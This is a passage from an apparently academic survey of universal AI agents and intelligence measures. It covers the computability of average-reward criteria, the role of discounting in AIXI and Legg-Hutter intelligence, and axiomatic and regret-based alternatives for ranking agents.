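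Becher, Heiber and Slaman (2013), in *Normal Numbers and the Borel Hierarchy*, study the related question of whether every block of digits in a computable stream occurs with the frequency expected of random digits. They start from questions of the form "for every x, do only finitely many y have some property that a program can check?", which are at level 4 and in general no lower. They convert each question into a program that prints a stream of digits.

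A simpler construction does the same for the limit average. It starts with an infinite list of programs, each of which prints a star from time to time, and the question is whether every program prints only finitely many stars. The construction builds a stream whose running average normally stays close to 1/2. For each star from program number x, the stream gives 1s until the average reaches 1/2 + 2^(−x−1), then 0s until the average is back to 1/2. If every program prints finitely many stars, these swings shrink to zero and the limit average is 1/2. If program 3 prints infinitely many, the average moves between 1/2 and 9/16 infinitely often, so it has no limit. Deciding whether a computable stream has a limit average is therefore at level 4 too.

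When the limit average exists, it is limit computable, because the running averages converge to it. Downey, Jockusch and Schupp (2013), in *Asymptotic Density and Computably Enumerable Sets*, report that every limit-computable number between 0 and 1 is the limit average of some computable stream of 0s and 1s. They also prove that the lower averages of such streams are exactly the numbers in that range that a program with a halting oracle can approximate from below. Some of these numbers are not limit computable, so replacing the limit average with Majeed's "cheap trick" gives every stream a return but can raise that return to level 3.

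The lower average can also make it impossible to find a near-optimal policy at level 2, even in a known computable environment. Suppose the environment shows the agent a randomly chosen program, then offers a choice between a steady reward of 1/2 and a stream based on that program. The stream gives 1s by default. For each star the program prints, the stream gives 0s until its running average is below 0.1, then 1s until the average is above 0.9. Its lower average is 1 if the program prints finitely many stars and at most 0.1 if it prints infinitely many. A policy that always comes within 0.3 of the optimum has to choose correctly for every program, so its choices would reveal whether each program prints stars forever, which is a level 3 question. With discounting, a near-optimal policy in the same environment is computable.

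For the upper average, finding the optimal value can be beyond all of these levels. Suppose the agent spells out an endless list of whole numbers by pressing a button, where each number is how many steps it waits before a press, and a program determines which finite lists are allowed. Waiting gives no reward. After each press, if the list so far is allowed, the environment gives rewards of 1 until the running average is above 0.9. Otherwise, it gives rewards of 0 forever. The best upper average is at least 0.9 if there is an endless list whose every beginning is allowed, and 0 if there is not. Deciding whether such a list exists is a standard example of a problem beyond every level of this hierarchy.

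## Stating a goal for a universal agent without a universal criterion

None of the undiscounted criteria in the earlier sections works in every computable environment. Anyone who defines a universal agent or measures an agent's intelligence therefore has to decide how much weight to give later rewards, and different choices favour different agents.

### Where time enters the measure of intelligence

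Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula for the universal intelligence Υ of a policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

A policy π's score is the weighted sum of its values V(π, μ) over every environment μ in a class E. The weights are the ones in AIXI's prior. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximizes this sum.

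The formula ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation scores higher. Remembering two steps instead of one raises the program's score, and so does looking two steps ahead.

The choice of how to weigh reward over time can be made in V or in E. If V were a geometrically discounted return, E could include every computable environment, but each discount factor γ would give a different measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter want a single definition, so they use total reward as V and restrict E to environments where that total never exceeds 1. The weighting of reward over time is then part of each environment instead of part of V.

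Legg and Hutter also see that time matters to the concept of intelligence itself. They say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on whether an agent has to manage a task immediately, after some learning, or only eventually. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. This seems reasonable, but it gives no way to compare an agent that learns quickly and then levels off with a slower one that ends up better.

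### Two horizons on one slide

One of Legg and Hutter's test environments is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down at the next step and gets 16 times the reward for resting at that step. All rewards halve at each step, which keeps the total below 1. An agent that considers only the next reward prefers to rest, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

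In a variant of this example, the slide is taller and the rewards no longer shrink. The agent receives a reward of 1/16 for each step it rests. Climbing takes five steps, during which the agent receives no reward and cannot turn back. Sliding down on the sixth step gives a reward of 1.

| What the agent maximizes | Always rest | Always climb | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 steps | 0.31 | 0 | Rest |
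| Total over 6 steps | 0.38 | 1 | Climb |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.016 | Rest |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.95 | 0.063 | 0.146 | Climb |
| Limit average | 0.063 | 0.167 | Climb |

For geometric discounting, the choice changes at a γ of about 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.95 can both know this environment perfectly and still choose differently, and more evidence or computing power would not change that. The horizon is part of the goal, because someone who plans to switch the agent off after five steps should want it to rest, while someone who plans to leave it running should want it to climb.

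It also affects the measure of intelligence. The tall slide is not in Legg and Hutter's class, because its total reward is infinite. If its rewards halve at every step, it is in the class, and resting earns more than climbing. If they shrink in proportion to 1/(k(k + 1)), as under quadratic discounting, climbing is better after the first few steps. Both versions belong to E, so their weights determine which choice scores higher, as with "left" and "right".

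### Making the discount part of the goal

The simplest response is to choose a discount and state it as part of the goal. Majeed takes this approach, using geometric discounting for the rest of the thesis after saying that the right choice of return is unsettled. Majeed also notes that people prefer discounting mainly because it converges well.

Recent work on universal agents mostly does the same. *From AGI to ASI* names three core assumptions behind AIXI: the environment is computable, simpler environments are more probable according to the universal prior, and someone has specified a time horizon or a discounting scheme. It justifies the prior and Bayesian updating from first principles, but not any particular discount. It explains that when a task has no fixed end, the trade-off between near and distant rewards "has no unique optimal solution".

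Hutter and Legg, who co-wrote the 2026 formulation, had both previously tried to do without a chosen time scale. The formulation leaves that choice to the designer, which seems right. But it also summarizes the intelligence measure as expected cumulative reward over all computable environments. Without the horizon or the cap, that sum is infinite for every agent.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, an agent whose design and goal both depend on the discount. AIQI predicts the discounted reward that would follow each action over the next H steps, rather than modeling its environment as AIXI does. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a small fixed probability. It learns from its past returns, each of which it can calculate only after H steps.

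To cover all but 1% of the discount weight, H must be 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the required H grows without limit, so the method has no direct undiscounted version. With suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum if its hypotheses about returns include the true one. This condition is demanding because the true returns depend on AIQI's own behaviour.

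*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changes AIXI in a different way. Its agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else, which can lead two similar agents to cooperate. But their goal is still a geometrically discounted sum of rewards.

Fixing a discount gives every policy a definite value in every computable environment, including AIXI's mixture. But results about the optimal agent then describe a family of agents, one for each discount. A high score under one γ may not mean much to someone who cares about a longer period.

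### What the axioms allow

Axioms of rational choice could in principle narrow down the discount. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which goals an agent can pursue by maximizing a sum of rewards. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and start with the four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

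- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The first four axioms hold if and only if some utility function on histories represents the preference through its expected value. Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step t before two different histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t but not on the histories. If γ(t) is 1, the agent does not care which of two equally likely histories the step delays.

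Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for which

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives geometric discounting, and γ(t) = 1 everywhere gives total reward. The axioms allow both. They do not tell the designer which discount to use, but they do show that it follows from the designer's preferences, just as the rewards do. This supports treating the discount as part of the goal.

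Some goals violate these axioms. Maximizing one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit can violate both independence and continuity. The running average, used as a utility for finite histories, satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. Putting a reward of 0 before a single 1 lowers the average from 1 to 1/2, which requires γ(t) to be 1/2, but putting it before nine 1s lowers the average from 1 to 9/10, which requires γ(t) to be 9/10.

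Even so, Bowling and colleagues can accommodate much of what people want from average reward. They compare policies after the same number of steps, so the policy with the higher average also has the higher total. They prove that if one policy has a higher limit average than another, its expected total reward eventually becomes higher and stays higher. Comparing totals also distinguishes some policies that the limit average ranks equally, such as pressing the button from the earlier example at step 1 and pressing it at step 2.

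Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a different set of seven axioms about pairs of a starting state and a policy. They again imply that value is a reward plus a discounted future value. The discount can depend on the state and action, and can exceed 1 for some of them, provided that there is discounting in the long run.

Pitis gives an example of why one fixed γ may not be enough. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down to the next path but never climb back up. Walking the low path forever has a utility of 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities to plans that involve jumping. With γ = 0.9, the only rewards that fit the utilities of the best plans give the high path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No γ below 1 fits all the utilities, though they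 satisfy the seven axioms.

The limit average satisfies six of Pitis's axioms, where the limits exist, but violates the seventh, horizon continuity. This axiom requires that if an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches permanently to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. Pressing the first for n steps and the second forever after has a limit average of 0 for every n, but pressing the first forever has a limit average of 1.

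The limit average satisfies Pitis's equation trivially, with every reward set to 0 and every discount set to 1. At each step, all of the value still lies in the future, so an agent can keep postponing reward without lowering its prospects.

Pitis calls horizon continuity a mild form of impatience, but it matters more than the other axioms to the question of whether to discount, because under it a change of behaviour far enough in the future hardly matters. Someone who wants an undiscounted goal would reject that assumption, so the axioms give them little independent reason to change their mind.

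Pitis also proves that if the axioms hold and an optimal policy exists, then for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the same policy optimal, with the same optimal values. This makes a fixed discount look less restrictive. On the tall slide, for instance, we could give a reward of 1/6 at each of the six steps of climbing and sliding down. Climbing would then be better than resting for every γ.

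But to set these rewards, the designer must already know that climbing is better, which a universal agent is supposed to work out for itself. The new rewards can also rank the suboptimal policies in the wrong order, as on the cliff. This matters little if the agent will find the best policy, but a great deal for a measure of intelligence, because any agent we can build will fall short of the best policy in most environments.

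### Giving the agent a utility over histories

Another response is to drop the fifth axiom and give the agent a utility for each history, which allows many more goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that, in some environments, no reward based only on the current state and action can express certain tasks. In one type of example, which Bowling and colleagues analyse, the agent should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. Whether an action is good in one state then depends on what the agent does in the other, which violates the fifth axiom.

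A utility over finite histories can always be converted into rewards by giving the agent a reward equal to the change in utility at each step. But these rewards may depend on the entire history. For example, if the utility is the running average reward and stands at 0.5, a reward of 1 raises it by 0.05 at step 10 but by only 0.005 at step 100. To calculate these changes, the agent only has to remember the number of steps and the total reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that other utilities may require a complete memory of the history, so an agent or designer with limited resources might be unable to calculate the rewards.

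Wyeth and Hutter's generalization of AIXI, described in the previous section, takes this approach for infinite histories. Their continuity condition guarantees an optimal policy but brings back a time scale. A utility over histories therefore lets designers state almost any preference about time, but they still have to choose one.

### Leaving some policies unranked

A designer who doesn't want to choose a time scale could accept that some policies can't be ranked against each other. Bowling and colleagues' rule for comparing policies allows this. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the distribution over histories it has produced by each step is at least as good as the other's. With γ(t) = 1, this means that its expected total reward eventually stays at least as high.

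On the tall slide, always climbing is ahead of always resting at every step from the sixth onwards, so the rule ranks climbing higher without a discount or horizon. But neither the doubling-run stream nor a steady 0.4 stays ahead of the other, so the rule, like overtaking, cannot rank them, even though the first axiom requires a complete ranking of finite histories.

Bowling and colleagues mention that the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness, so a partial ranking need not be irrational. But an agent with a partial ranking may have no best policy to choose, as in Hutter's holiday example.

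A partial ranking is also awkward for measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up values across environments, so it needs a number for each one. One could instead compare two agents' expected total reward in AIXI's mixture after n steps, and call one agent more intelligent if it eventually stays ahead. This comparison needs neither a discount nor a cap on total reward, since the totals are finite at every step. But in general neither agent is guaranteed to stay ahead, so many pairs might have no ranking.

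### Restricting the environments

A designer can also keep an undiscounted goal and limit the environments in which the agent has to pursue it. Most positive results about average reward take this approach, including Ryabko and Hutter's theorem for value-stable environments.

*From AGI to ASI* considers restricting the class of environments for a different reason: average performance over all computable worlds may not show how useful a system is in ours. It warns that any restriction makes additional strong assumptions, at least implicitly. Changing the programming language that determines the weights would be a milder alternative, but it would not remove the environments in which an undiscounted criterion fails.

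The assumptions matter because a Bayesian agent that assigns an environment zero probability will never raise that probability, whatever it observes. If no environment in the class has traps, the agent will treat every mistake as recoverable. This is harmless in a simulator that can be restarted, but an agent acting in the real world might destroy itself while exploring.

### Regret in a single life

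Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object to assuming that an agent can return to earlier states. As an example, they write, "You, the reader, can never revisit the state before you read these words." They are interested in agents that never stop learning and live only once. Such an agent has no separate training and testing periods, and nobody can restart its world many times to estimate its expected return.

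They propose to judge the agent by whether it would have done better to change its behaviour in the situations it actually encountered. A "deviation" is a systematic change to the policies the agent selects, such as replacing all of them with one fixed policy. The regret for a deviation over T steps is

(1/T) Σ [return with the deviation from step t − return without it]

where the sum runs over t = 1, …, T. Both returns are expected values given the agent's actual history, and both cover a limited stretch of steps after t, with a discount that starts afresh at each t. The agent is "hindsight rational" for a set of deviations if the regret for each of them approaches zero or less. The environment can be almost anything, since the standard compares the agent only with the chosen deviations.

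This approach still needs a time scale. Bowling and Elelimy use a discount γ and an evaluation horizon H long enough to cover nearly all of the discount's weight. In a footnote they suggest that γ could be 1, in which case H determines how far ahead the agent is responsible for the effects of its actions. For example, with γ = 1 and "always climb" as the deviation, an agent that always rests on the tall slide has no regret if the returns cover five rewards, because climbing would have earned less. If they cover six, its regret is 1 − 6/16 = 0.625, however long it has been resting.

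Averaging over time removes the discount from the agent's own side of the comparison. If we multiply the returns by 1 − γ, almost every reward is counted in the returns from many starting points, with weights that add up to nearly 1, so the average is close to the agent's ordinary running average. The discount remains on the other side because each deviation starts from the agent's actual history, so the rewards that follow different deviations belong to different runs.

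Bowling and Elelimy discuss several objections, including that nobody can observe what a deviation would have earned. They reply that if the agent acts randomly enough, one can estimate this by giving more weight to the runs in which it happened to act as the deviation would have. These estimates become very noisy over long periods because the weights grow so large. If the agent has a 10% chance of matching the deviation at each step, a run of five matching actions gets a weight of 100,000.

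Another objection is that an agent that had followed the deviation from the beginning would have faced different situations. Bowling and Elelimy accept this and say they deliberately limit their standard to the situations the agent did face. An agent can therefore fall into a trap and still meet the standard, as it can with asymptotic optimality. In Heaven and Hell, only the first step can add to the regret. With γ = 0.95, that step adds at most 20 to the sum, so the average regret is at most 0.02 after 1,000 steps and tends to zero.

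Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure cannot rank all agents, though a partial ordering may be possible. Two agents in the same environment generally have different histories, so a lower regret does not show that one is better than the other. Bowling and Elelimy recommend hindsight rationality for judging whether an agent adapts well to its own circumstances. They say researchers may still have to use expected discounted return for leaderboards and benchmarks.
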